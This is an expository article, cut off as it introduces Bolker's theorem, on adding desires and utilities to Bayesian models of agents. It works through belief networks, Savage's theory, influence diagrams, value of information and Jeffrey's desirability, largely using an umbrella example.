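# Representing desires and utilities alongside beliefs in Bayesian models of agents

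## Belief networks and what they leave out

A Bayesian model of an agent represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. These probabilities alone do not determine what the agent will do, because two agents with the same beliefs may want different things. Researchers in decision theory, artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy have proposed several ways of adding desires to such a model. They disagree about whether a desire is a separate quantity or a special kind of probability.

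### Probability as degree of belief

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, or credence, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first, Probabilism, requires credences to behave like probabilities. No credence may be negative, the credences in a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The second, the Principle of Conditionalization, requires a person who learns some evidence to reduce to zero their credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, and to scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again, so that someone who was twice as confident in one surviving possibility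 as in another still is.

The probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is therefore the share of e's probability that falls on cases where h is also true. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 9.1*, write this as

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e).

Since P(h and e) also equals P(e | h) × P(h), a substitution gives Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Bayes' rule is useful because people often know how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and want to know how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(h | e) is its posterior probability.

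The best-known argument for Probabilism uses betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in some proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which adds up to more than 1. If credences fix the prices at which people will bet, this person will pay $75 for a ticket that wins $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so the person has spent $105 to get $100. The encyclopedia also describes the obvious worry that a person who loathes the anxiety of gambling may turn down a cheap bet on something she is very confident of. So even an argument about belief alone relies on an assumption about what the person wants. The same problem arises for anyone who tries to infer beliefs from choices.

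### From a table of credences to a network

With many variables, a complete table of credences becomes unmanageable. A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a compact substitute. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Belief Networks*, constructs one as follows. Put the variables in some order. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of all of them is the product of each variable's probability given all the earlier ones. Usually most of the earlier variables are redundant. For each variable, keep as its "parents" a minimal set of earlier variables such that, for someone who knows the parents, the other earlier variables carry no further information. Then draw an arrow from each parent to the variable. The result is a directed graph without cycles, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents.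 Together the tables define one joint distribution:

P(x1, ..., xn) = ∏ P(xi | parents of xi).

The textbook's example has six yes-or-no variables: tampering with a fire alarm, a fire, the alarm, smoke, people leaving the building, and a report that they are leaving. The network needs 12 numbers, whereas an unrestricted joint distribution would need 63. It also reproduces a familiar pattern of reasoning. The report raises the probability of fire from 0.01 to 0.23 and that of tampering from 0.02 to 0.40. If someone also sees smoke, the probability of fire rises to 0.96 and that of tampering falls to 0.03, because the fire now accounts for the report. Smoke alone does not change the probability of tampering.

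A smaller network is enough for most of what matters about wants. It has two variables, the weather and the forecast, with an arrow from the first to the second. Rain has a probability of 0.3. A bad forecast, i.e. a forecast of rain, has a probability of 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.1 if it is going to stay dry. Multiplying along the arrow gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for rain with a bad forecast and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for dry weather with a bad forecast. A bad forecast therefore has a total probability of 0.31, and

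P(rain | bad forecast) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77.

After a good forecast the same calculation gives 0.06 / 0.69, or about 0.09.

The arrow does not have to represent a cause. If we reverse it, set the probability of a bad forecast to 0.31, and use the two posteriors just computed as the second table, the network defines the same joint distribution, so either version works for someone who only observes and predicts.

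### Adding utilities

This network does not determine whether a person should take an umbrella. It has no variable for the umbrella. Adding one, with a table of the probability that the person takes an umbrella given the forecast, would predict what the person does without giving them a reason to do it.

What is missing becomes clear from *One-Off Decisions*, in the same textbook, which lists three assumptions behind basic decision theory: agents know which actions are open to them, each action has a probability distribution over outcomes, and utilities of outcomes express the agent's preferences. A belief network can supply the distributions. The actions and the utilities have to come from somewhere else. (Influence diagrams add them as extra nodes of the graph.)

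A utility function gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome).

A rational agent, on this theory, chooses an action for which the average is highest. For a person who has not yet seen a forecast, and whose umbrella has no effect on the weather, the numbers might be these:

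| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 70 | 80 | 77 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 100 | 70 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70. The person should therefore take the umbrella, even though rain is less likely than not.

The example is adapted from one in the textbook's *Sequential Decisions*, where carrying an umbrella on a dry day is worth 20 instead of 80. That change alone lowers the expected utility of taking the umbrella to 35, so the person should leave it at home, even though the people in the two versions have the same beliefs about the weather. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the same point about an autonomous drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. Levine adds that a friendly goal is not enough, since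 a drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination will set the pizza down in traffic.

The probability at which an action becomes worthwhile also depends on utilities, so it can't be derived from the belief network alone. With the numbers in the table, taking the umbrella is the better choice once the probability of rain exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. In the fire alarm case, *Sequential Decisions* assigns a loss of 200 to calling the fire department and 5,000 to not calling during a fire, so calling is worthwhile once the probability of fire reaches 4%. A single report gives a probability of 23%, well above that threshold.

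The numbers are partly arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the classic theorem about preferences between lotteries, i.e. probability distributions over outcomes. As Levine states it, the preferences must satisfy four conditions: any two lotteries are comparable, preferences do not run in circles, small changes in probability do not cause abrupt reversals, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change the preference between them. An agent whose preferences meet all four behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For example, doubling all four utilities in the table and adding 10 to each gives expected utilities of 164 and 150, and the choice stays the same.

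Utilities still have meaning despite that freedom. A utility of 80 for a dry day with an umbrella means that the person would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of a dry day without an umbrella and a 20% chance of being caught in the rain. However, the theorem assumes the probabilities in such lotteries and derives only the utilities.

### Direction of fit

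Probabilities and utilities are both numbers, and philosophers have tried to explain why the first represent beliefs and the second represent desires. The usual answer is that beliefs and desires differ in "direction of fit". The idea goes back to a story Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957, about a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record does not match the purchases, the mistake is in the record. But if the purchases do not match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did, and he corrects it by changing the contents of the basket, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*. A belief is like the detective's record and should change to match the world, while a desire is like the shopping list because satisfying it means changing the world.

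The umbrella model has this difference built in. If the person looks out of the window and sees rain, conditionalization reduces the probability of a dry day to zero, but the utility of a dry day without an umbrella stays at 100.

Turning the metaphor into a definition has proved harder. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that a belief tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the opposite content, whereas a desire tends to endure and disposes its holder to bring about what is desired. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives the counterexample of an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The definition could be limited to perceptions that the holder accepts as accurate, but accepting a perception as accurate is itself a belief,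 so the definition would presuppose what it was meant to explain. The definition also fails for some desires, since a fair-weather fan really does want the team to win but stops wanting it when the team starts losing. Sobel and Copp think that normative versions, on which beliefs *ought* to fit the world and the world ought to fit desires, are circular in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reported little sign of a consensus.

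These objections are serious for anyone who wants to explain what makes a state of mind a belief. They matter less to someone building a formal model, who can stipulate which numbers evidence may revise. A robot described in *Direction of Fit*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, shows how much this choice matters. The robot brought a prior to each handshake, and a single parameter set how far it updated this prior on contact. At a high setting, the prior worked like a belief, because the robot updated it completely, and the handshake was limp. At a low setting, the same prior worked like a desire, because the robot did not update it, and the grip was firm and forceful.

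### The Humean view

Followers of David Hume consider the difference between beliefs and desires fundamental. They hold that action needs both, and that desires do not reduce to beliefs. As Lewis (1999) formulates this view in *Desire as belief*, people are disposed to do whatever will serve their desires according to their beliefs, and without desires nothing would ever move them to one thing more than another. Expected utility calculations are consistent with this. If all four outcomes in the umbrella table have a utility of 50, both options have an expected utility of 50 whatever the chance of rain, so even a perfect forecast would not favor either one. Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger version of the view, which adds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises.

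This is plausible only if "desire" is understood broadly. Lewis considers a member of a philosophy department who votes against an affable old friend and for a disagreeable candidate, because the disagreeable one is slightly better at philosophy and the appointment would, all things considered, be good. Opponents of Hume say that a belief about what is good moves this person against all desire. Lewis answers that wanting to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one. A utility function can represent both kinds of desire, since it represents how an agent ranks outcomes, and by how much, but not how the agent feels about them. A fair objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to some philosophers, is that a theory that counts every disposition to pursue something as a desire misses an important distinction, because judging a thing good and wanting it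 seem to be very different states.

The Humean view also allows desires to change when beliefs do. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) describes the standard picture, in which a probability function represents beliefs and a utility function represents desires. An agent's desire for something that could come about in several ways is an average over those ways, weighted by the agent's beliefs. Only the desire for a completely specified possibility is independent of belief. For example, a bad forecast lowers the expected utility of taking the umbrella from 77 to about 72, and of leaving it from 70 to about 23, while all four entries in the table remain the same. The person now has much more reason to want the umbrella as a means of staying dry, but cares about staying dry exactly as much as before.

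An agent needs desires as well as beliefs, but theories differ on where in the model desires belong. The statistician Leonard Savage, and later the designers of influence diagrams, kept them in a utility function separate from the probabilities, as in the umbrella table. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker instead defined desirability on the same propositions that have probabilities, including propositions about the agent's own acts. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal is itself a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make its observations match that distribution. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, which Lewis attacked and Bradley and List partly defend, an agent desires something to the degree that it believes the thing is good.

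## Utility as a separate part of the model: Savage and influence diagrams

The most common way to add desires to a model is to add a separate utility function without changing the probabilities. The best argument for doing so is a theorem in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), which assumes seven postulates about preferences among acts. If a person's preferences satisfy them, exactly one probability function can combine with a utility function so that the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique in the same sense as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well.

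### States, consequences and acts

A state, in this theory, is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that attaches a consequence to every state, so two acts that lead to the same consequences in every state are the same act. Savage's example is a cook with five good eggs already in a bowl, who must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten:

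| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

All the uncertainty in this table is in the columns, and everything the cook cares about is in the cells. Probabilities therefore belong to states and utilities to consequences. (Jeffrey's rival theory gives up this division and does without a separate category of acts.)

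A cook may also be unsure what an act would lead to, such as whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet. Savage handles this by adding states. The two possible conditions of the egg and the two possible answers to that question make four states, and each act again has a definite consequence in each. He handles a series of decisions by adding acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and making toast if it turns out to be rotten. Such an act is a policy, and the person chooses one at the outset. Savage summed this up in the proverb "Look before you leap". He conceded that nobody could follow it completely, since even planning a picnic would involve too many policies. In practice, people reduce a problem to a "small world" before they think it through, and he knew of no general rule for choosing the small world.

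### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

The first postulate requires that the person can compare any two acts and that the comparisons contain no cycles. The second comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy it without knowing. The formal version does not mention knowledge. If two acts have the same consequences as each other whenever some event fails to occur, then replacing those shared consequences with different shared ones must not change the preference between the acts.

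Critics of a theory that rests on postulates can say exactly which ones they reject, and the statistician Dennis Lindley thought it their duty to do so, according to *On rereading Savage* (2021). Many have picked the second postulate, because of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them would also rather have a 10% chance of five million than an 11% chance of one million. Suppose that 100 numbered tickets decide the outcome. Eighty-nine pay a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes, and the other 11 offer the same options in both choices. The second postulate therefore rules out this pair of preferences.

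Savage accepted that people often depart from his postulates. He wanted them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to check beliefs. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he had no trouble reversing one of the three preferences.

The next two postulates are the main ones that separate beliefs from desires. Under the third, learning that an event has occurred cannot reverse a preference between two consequences. Savage considered an apparent counterexample, in which someone on the way to a picnic prefers buying a bathing suit to buying a tennis racket, but changes their mind on learning that there is no water nearby. He replied that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence in his sense. Consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or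 sitting on the beach with a useless racket while everyone else swims, and news about the location does not change which of these is better.

According to the fourth postulate, a person's choice of which event to stake a prize on does not depend on the size of the prize. Suppose we promise someone a dollar if an egg of their choice turns out to be good, and they choose the brown egg over the white one. They should make the same choice for a penny. Savage defines considering the brown egg more likely to be good as making this choice.

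A person whose tastes changed with the facts would violate the third postulate, and a person who thought an event more likely because more money depended on it would violate the fourth. When neither happens, the person's preferences already separate belief from desire, and a model can represent each with its own function. This is the strongest case for keeping the two apart, but it assumes that a consequence has the same value in every state.

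The remaining postulates are more technical. The fifth rules out a person who is indifferent to everything, and the seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. The sixth requires that the world can be divided into pieces as improbable as we like, which lets us turn a ranking of events into numerical probabilities. Repeated coin tosses can provide these pieces. Suppose a person regards all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses as equally likely. If they would rather stake a prize on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather stake it on any 308 than on rain, their credence in rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Longer sequences narrow the range further.

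With the probabilities in hand, every act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery, and Savage could adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof to obtain the utilities. The expected utility of an act f is then

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. An unexpected result, which Savage and the mathematician Peter Fishburn discovered after the first edition, is that the seven postulates also force utility to have an upper and a lower bound. Pascal, who held that salvation has infinite utility, could not have accepted them.

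The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar theorem in 1926, but he worked in the opposite direction, from utilities to probabilities. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, explains how Ramsey separated the contributions that beliefs and desires make to a choice. Ramsey began with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person. Suppose the person prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if the proposition is true, snow if it is false" and the reverse bargain. Then their credence in the proposition must be one half. We can use such a proposition to find the midpoint between any two utilities, and repeated halving produces a complete scale. We can then use these utilities to calculate the person's other credences. For example, if taking the umbrella has a utility of 70 in rain and 80 in dry weather, and the person is indifferent between taking it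 and a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 77, their credence in rain is (77 − 80) / (70 − 80) = 0.3.

### Influence diagrams

Like a complete table of credences, a table like the cook's becomes unmanageable once there are many uncertain facts or several decisions. The remedy here is an influence diagram. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed the method in the 1970s for decision analysis, the practice of helping organisations to make difficult choices. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of their original paper, presents the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can understand. In a retrospective on the method, Howard and Matheson (2005) write that it replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees, in which every combination of choices and chance events needs its own branch.

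Researchers in automated reasoning took less interest in influence diagrams at first. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, attributes this to the original diagrams' lack of a formal account of how to break a joint distribution into modules, read independencies off a graph, or compute efficiently. Belief networks had a formal account of all three from the start and became the focus of research. Current textbooks define an influence diagram as a belief network with extra nodes.

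There are three kinds of node, and an arrow has a different meaning depending on the kind it enters. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* sets them out as follows:

| Node | Usual shape | What an arrow into it means |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Oval | The probabilities of this variable depend on the variable at the other end |
| Decision | Rectangle | The agent will know the value of that variable when it decides |
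| Utility | Diamond | The agent's utility depends on that variable |

The umbrella problem needs four nodes and four arrows. One arrow runs from the weather to the forecast, as in the belief network, and another from the forecast to the umbrella decision. The weather and the umbrella decision each have an arrow to the utility node. Because no arrow runs from the weather to the decision, the person has to choose without seeing the weather. The lack of an arrow from the decision to the weather means that carrying an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain, and the lack of one from the forecast to the utility node means that the person cares about forecasts only for what they indicate about the weather.

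The weather and the forecast have probability tables, and the utility node has a table of utilities, but the decision node has no table at all. Filling it in is the purpose of the exercise. The result is a policy, here a rule that says whether to take the umbrella after each forecast, so an influence diagram is a compact way of writing down one of Savage's small worlds. It is more flexible in one respect, since an arrow may run from a decision to a chance node when an act changes the probabilities. (Whether such an arrow must represent a cause is a further question.)

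### What a forecast is worth

To solve the umbrella diagram, we find the probability of rain given each forecast, and for each forecast pick the option with the higher expected utility. We use the probabilities and utilities from the previous section.

| Forecast | Probability of this forecast | Probability of rain after it | EU of taking the umbrella | EU of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.31 | 0.77 | 72.3 | 22.6 |
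| Good | 0.69 | 0.09 | 79.1 | 91.3 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella after a bad forecast and leave it at home after a good one. Its expected utility is 0.31 × 72.3 + 0.69 × 91.3 = 85.4. Of the three other policies, always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 77, never taking it has 70, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests has 61.6.

Without a forecast, the best the person could do was 77. The forecast is therefore worth 85.4 − 77 = 8.4, which is its value of information. In general,

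value of information = Σ P(observation) × (highest EU after that observation) − (highest EU without observing).

For an agent that maximises expected utility, a free observation never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it. But its value can easily be zero. Suppose the forecast were right only 60% of the time, in rain and in dry weather alike. After a good forecast, the probability of rain would be 0.12 / 0.54 = 2/9, at which taking the umbrella and leaving it are equally good. After a bad forecast, the probability would be higher. The person could then do no better than take the umbrella every day, so the forecast would have no value to them even though it carries information about the weather.

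Someone who knew the weather in advance would take the umbrella on rainy days and leave it at home on dry ones, for an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91. That is 14 more than the 77 expected without a forecast, so no forecast could be worth more than 14.

### Several decisions

When there is more than one decision, we start with the last and work backwards. In the textbook's fire alarm problem, an agent that receives a report of people leaving a building can check for smoke before it decides whether to call the fire department. Checking lowers utility by 20. As before, calling lowers it by 200, and failing to call during a fire lowers it by 5,000. Suppose there is smoke in 90% of fires and 1% of the time when there is no fire, and that the agent sees the smoke if and only if it checks.

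The last decision is whether to call. An agent that looks and sees smoke is 96% sure there is a fire, so it should call. If it looks and sees no smoke, the probability of fire drops from 23% to about 3%, just below the 4% at which calling becomes worthwhile, so it should not call. An agent that has not looked should call, which gives a utility of −200.

Given these answers, looking has an expected cost of about 178: 20 for the check, 43 for calls and 115 for the few fires that produce no smoke. This is less than 200, so the agent's first decision should be to look.

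Working backwards depends on a condition that the textbook calls no-forgetting. The decisions must have a fixed order, and at each one the agent must know its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them. In the fire alarm problem, an agent that does not see smoke may have looked and found none, or may not have looked. If it forgot which, its best response to seeing no smoke would depend on what it tends to do at the first decision, and its best choice at the first decision would depend on how it will respond at the second, so it could not settle either one first.

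### Acts that nobody could perform

In these examples, a designer specifies the probabilities and utilities as part of the model. Whether Savage's theorem justifies attributing such functions to a person is a harder question. One difficulty is the number of preferences the theorem requires. In its simplest form, every function from states to consequences counts as an act, and the person must have preferences among all of them.

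The umbrella problem has two kinds of weather and four consequences (rain or dry weather, with or without an umbrella), so there are 16 such functions. Before any forecast, the person can choose between two of them. Of the other 14, 12 pair at least one kind of weather with a consequence that contradicts it, such as getting caught in the rain on a dry day. Elliott (2017) observes in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds out Prediction* that such an act is not even metaphysically possible.

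Savage's theory cannot easily do without constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state, because it defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between the constant acts that produce them. His answer to the picnic example makes the problem with these acts worse. To protect the third postulate, he describes consequences in so much detail that they include facts about the world. A refreshing swim, for example, requires water. The more detailed a consequence is, the fewer states it is compatible with, but a constant act requires its consequence to be compatible with every state.

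Later work has reduced the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially the same result in 2018 with only two constant acts. This assumption is much easier to accept, since there may well be two consequences, such as winning and not winning a small sum of money, that could occur in any weather. The same notes mention that one can drop the requirement that every function be an act, but the theory then needs more structure elsewhere.

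### Probabilities for one's own acts

A second gap is that Savage's theorem gives no probabilities to a person's own acts. It assigns probabilities only to events, which are sets of states, and a state must leave open which act the person will choose. "I will take the umbrella" is therefore true in part of a state and false in the rest, so it is not an event and has no probability. Elliott points out that the same is true of any outcome that depends on one's choices, like eating dinner tomorrow. Rejecting the independence of states from acts does not solve the problem, because it arises if even one state is compatible with both performing and not performing an act. So the theorem can describe at most some of a person's credences, and an argument from it to Probabilism does not cover the rest.

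Some philosophers consider this a merit. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control, a view now known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Elliott disagrees, because he knows from experience that he usually chooses drinks with caffeine and can be confident of doing so again. On Spohn's view, he could be confident about his choice the day before and after making it, but would have no credence about it while choosing, and conditionalization does not allow a credence to vanish and then return.

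Influence diagrams suggest that both sides are partly right. We can solve the diagram without giving the decision node a probability table. But a person who has adopted the best umbrella policy and is still waiting for the forecast can work out that they will take the umbrella with probability 0.31, because that is the probability of a bad forecast. Elliott mentions a compromise from Wlodek Rabinowicz that fits this well, on which people have credences about their own acts but cannot use them as deliberators.

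### Having a utility function or only fitting one

The most damaging objection to using the theorem as a foundation is that, even if the proof is correct, it shows only that a certain description fits a person's preferences, not that the description is true of the person. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, compare this with describing a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. The theorem would still assign him the old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe what he believes or wants.

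The uniqueness result does not help, because it covers only descriptions that use a probability function and expected utility, and other descriptions fit the same preferences. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing every credence p with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in dry weather become about −0.57 and 1.33, which break the rules of probability. Dry weather still has the higher number, so the person would still rather stake a prize on it, and a different decision rule can adjust for the new numbers so that all the person's other preferences stay the same too.

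Something must therefore connect the two functions to the person's mind, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate fails. One candidate is an empirical claim that people's real beliefs and desires are the ones in the representation. But people violate the postulates, as in Allais's problem, and they do not seem to maximise expected utility in ordinary life. Many will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. If the claim is limited to people whose preferences do satisfy the postulates, there is no evidence for it, since psychologists have never studied such people. If the connection is instead a definition, anyone who has probabilities and utilities maximises expected utility automatically, and the advice to do so is empty.

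One reply from defenders is that decision theory was never about what goes on in the mind. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, rational people act *as if* they maximised expected utility and need not have the concept of expected utility. This position is coherent, but Meacham and Weisberg answer that it makes the theorem unnecessary, because "as if" adds almost nothing to the requirement that preferences obey the postulates.

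A better reply is to question the contrast between having beliefs and desires and fitting a description. On the interpretivist view, which Elliott traces to David Lewis and Patrick Maher, a person has whatever beliefs and desires belong to the best overall interpretation of their behavior. If one assignment of beliefs and desires makes perfect sense of everything they choose, no further fact could show that it is wrong. This view would answer the bank machine example only if the best interpretation covers more than choices. Most interpretivists agree that it does, since they also consider how beliefs respond to evidence. Considering this would also let them say what has changed in Holmes. However, if interpreters need more than a person's preferences to identify their beliefs, the preferences alone no longer determine those beliefs. Elliott adds that interpretivists do not have to assume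 expected utility. Similar theorems exist for theories that fit the experiments better, such as cumulative prospect theory.

Bradley reads Ramsey's theorem more modestly, as a solution to a problem of measurement. Ramsey assumed, as a useful approximation, that people act for the best expected result, and showed how to measure their beliefs if they do. All measurement presupposes some theory about the quantity being measured, so the assumption is acceptable, but the theorem cannot then also justify it. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes the still more modest view that an expected utility analysis is an argument comparing a decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and that the comparison is sometimes a poor one.

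One can also keep the two functions and give up the representation theorem. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with probabilities and utilities and derives the preferences that a person ought to have. He needs a dominance principle, that an act is preferable if it gives a better outcome in every state, and some principles about when to be indifferent. The most important of these is that an act remains exactly as good if it becomes better by some amount in one set of states and worse by the same amount in an equally probable set.

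In the umbrella example, these two principles are enough to show that the person ought to take the umbrella. We can divide the possibilities into ten equally probable parts, three with rain and seven without. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a utility of 0 in each rainy part and 100 in each dry one. If we move 9 units of utility from every dry part to every rainy part, each dry part loses 27 and each rainy part gains 63. The resulting act gives 63 in rain and 73 in dry weather, and by the trade-off principle it is as good as leaving the umbrella at home. Taking the umbrella gives 70 and 80, which is better by 7 in both cases. This margin is the difference between the expected utilities of 77 and 70, although we never calculated an average.

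Easwaran proves that dominance and trade-offs together yield every preference of standard expected utility theory between acts that share the same states and have finite expected values. His proofs also use a large collection of impossible acts, but only as hypothetical cases to which the norms apply, so nobody needs to have preferences about them. Someone who accepts the usual answers to Allais's problem can reject the trade-off principle and keep the rest of the framework. Maximising expected utility is again a requirement that a person can fail to meet, which would be impossible if preferences defined utilities. However, Easwaran's theory takes a person's probabilities and utilities as given, so it does not explain what it is to have them or how anyone else could discover them.

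## Desirability as a measure on propositions: Jeffrey and Bolker

Savage kept beliefs and desires apart by attaching probabilities to events and utilities to consequences. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey attached both to propositions. A person can judge the proposition "it will rain" to be likely or unlikely, and also good or bad. The proposition "I will take the umbrella" also has a probability and a desirability. As *Decision Theory* explains, acts differ from other propositions in Jeffrey's theory only because the agent can make them true.

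### Averaging over the ways a proposition can be true

A proposition can usually be true in more than one way. It may rain while the person has an umbrella, or while they do not. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of these ways, weighted by how probable each would be if the proposition were true. For two incompatible propositions A and B, this gives the desirability axiom:

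Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

To apply it to the umbrella problem, we need a probability that the person takes the umbrella. Suppose this probability is 1/2, whatever the weather and the forecast.

| Possibility | Probability | Desirability | Probability × desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | 0.15 | 70 | 10.5 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, umbrella | 0.35 | 80 | 28 |
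| Dry, no umbrella | 0.35 | 100 | 35 |

Rain has a total probability of 0.3, so Des(rain) = (10.5 + 0) / 0.3 = 35. Similarly, Des(dry) = (28 + 35) / 0.7 = 90. Since it must either rain or stay dry, the desirability of anything at all happening is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 90 = 73.5. Averaging over the acts gives the same figure. Taking the umbrella has a desirability of 77 and leaving it 70, which are the expected utilities from before, and with equal weights they average 73.5.

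In mathematics, a measure is a quantity whose value for a whole is the sum of its values for the separate parts. Probability and the last column of the table are both measures. Desirability is the ratio of the two, the last column divided by the probability. It is not itself a measure, since 35 and 90 do not add up to 73.5.

The desirability of the weather depends on what the person expects to do. If they were 90% sure of taking the umbrella, rain would have a desirability of 63 and dry weather 82, because someone who expects to have an umbrella has less to fear from rain. But taking the umbrella would still have a desirability of 77, and leaving it 70. The probability of an act affects the desirability of other propositions, but not the comparison between the acts. This weakens Spohn's objection to assigning probabilities to acts, because an agent can have these probabilities without basing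 its decision on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher James Joyce goes further and considers them often necessary for deliberation.

### The value of news

The desirability of rain can be understood as how good it would be to learn that it will rain. Jeffrey proposed setting the desirability of anything that is bound to be true at zero, since it is no news. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that good news then has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. To convert the umbrella numbers to this scale, we subtract 73.5 from each. Dry weather becomes +16.5, rain −38.5, taking the umbrella +3.5, and leaving it −3.5.

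Something can be good news without being worth bringing about. On the original scale, a bad forecast has a desirability of 47.4 and a good one 85.2, even though the person does not care about forecasts for their own sake. A bad forecast would disappoint them because of what it indicates about the weather, but they would gain nothing by bribing the forecaster to predict sunshine.

Acts raise the same difficulty, because an act can be a sign of something it does not cause. The encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that people often call the theory "evidentialist" because it is natural to think a proposition's desirability measures its value as a sign of good or bad results. Whether an agent should choose the act with the highest desirability is a separate question. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, suggests that the theory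 avoids objections on this point if we take it as a theory of what is good and not of what to do.

Learning that it will rain could change the person's desirabilities in two ways. If the four outcomes keep their desirabilities, rain stays at 35, and the desirability of a tautology drops to 35 as well. If we instead assign zero to whatever is certain, rain moves to zero, because it is no longer news. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson argued that this second result contradicts the usual assumption that learning a proposition leaves its desirability unchanged. Schwarz replies that these are two scales, and that arguing over which is right is like arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. He recommends keeping to one scale, and prefers the one on which the outcomes keep their values. That choice also preserves the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and desires.

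### What Bolker proved

So far we have taken the probabilities and desirabilities as given. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed how to derive both from a person's preferences among propositions, and presented the theorem to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967). The theorem's two main assumptions are conditions on these preferences.

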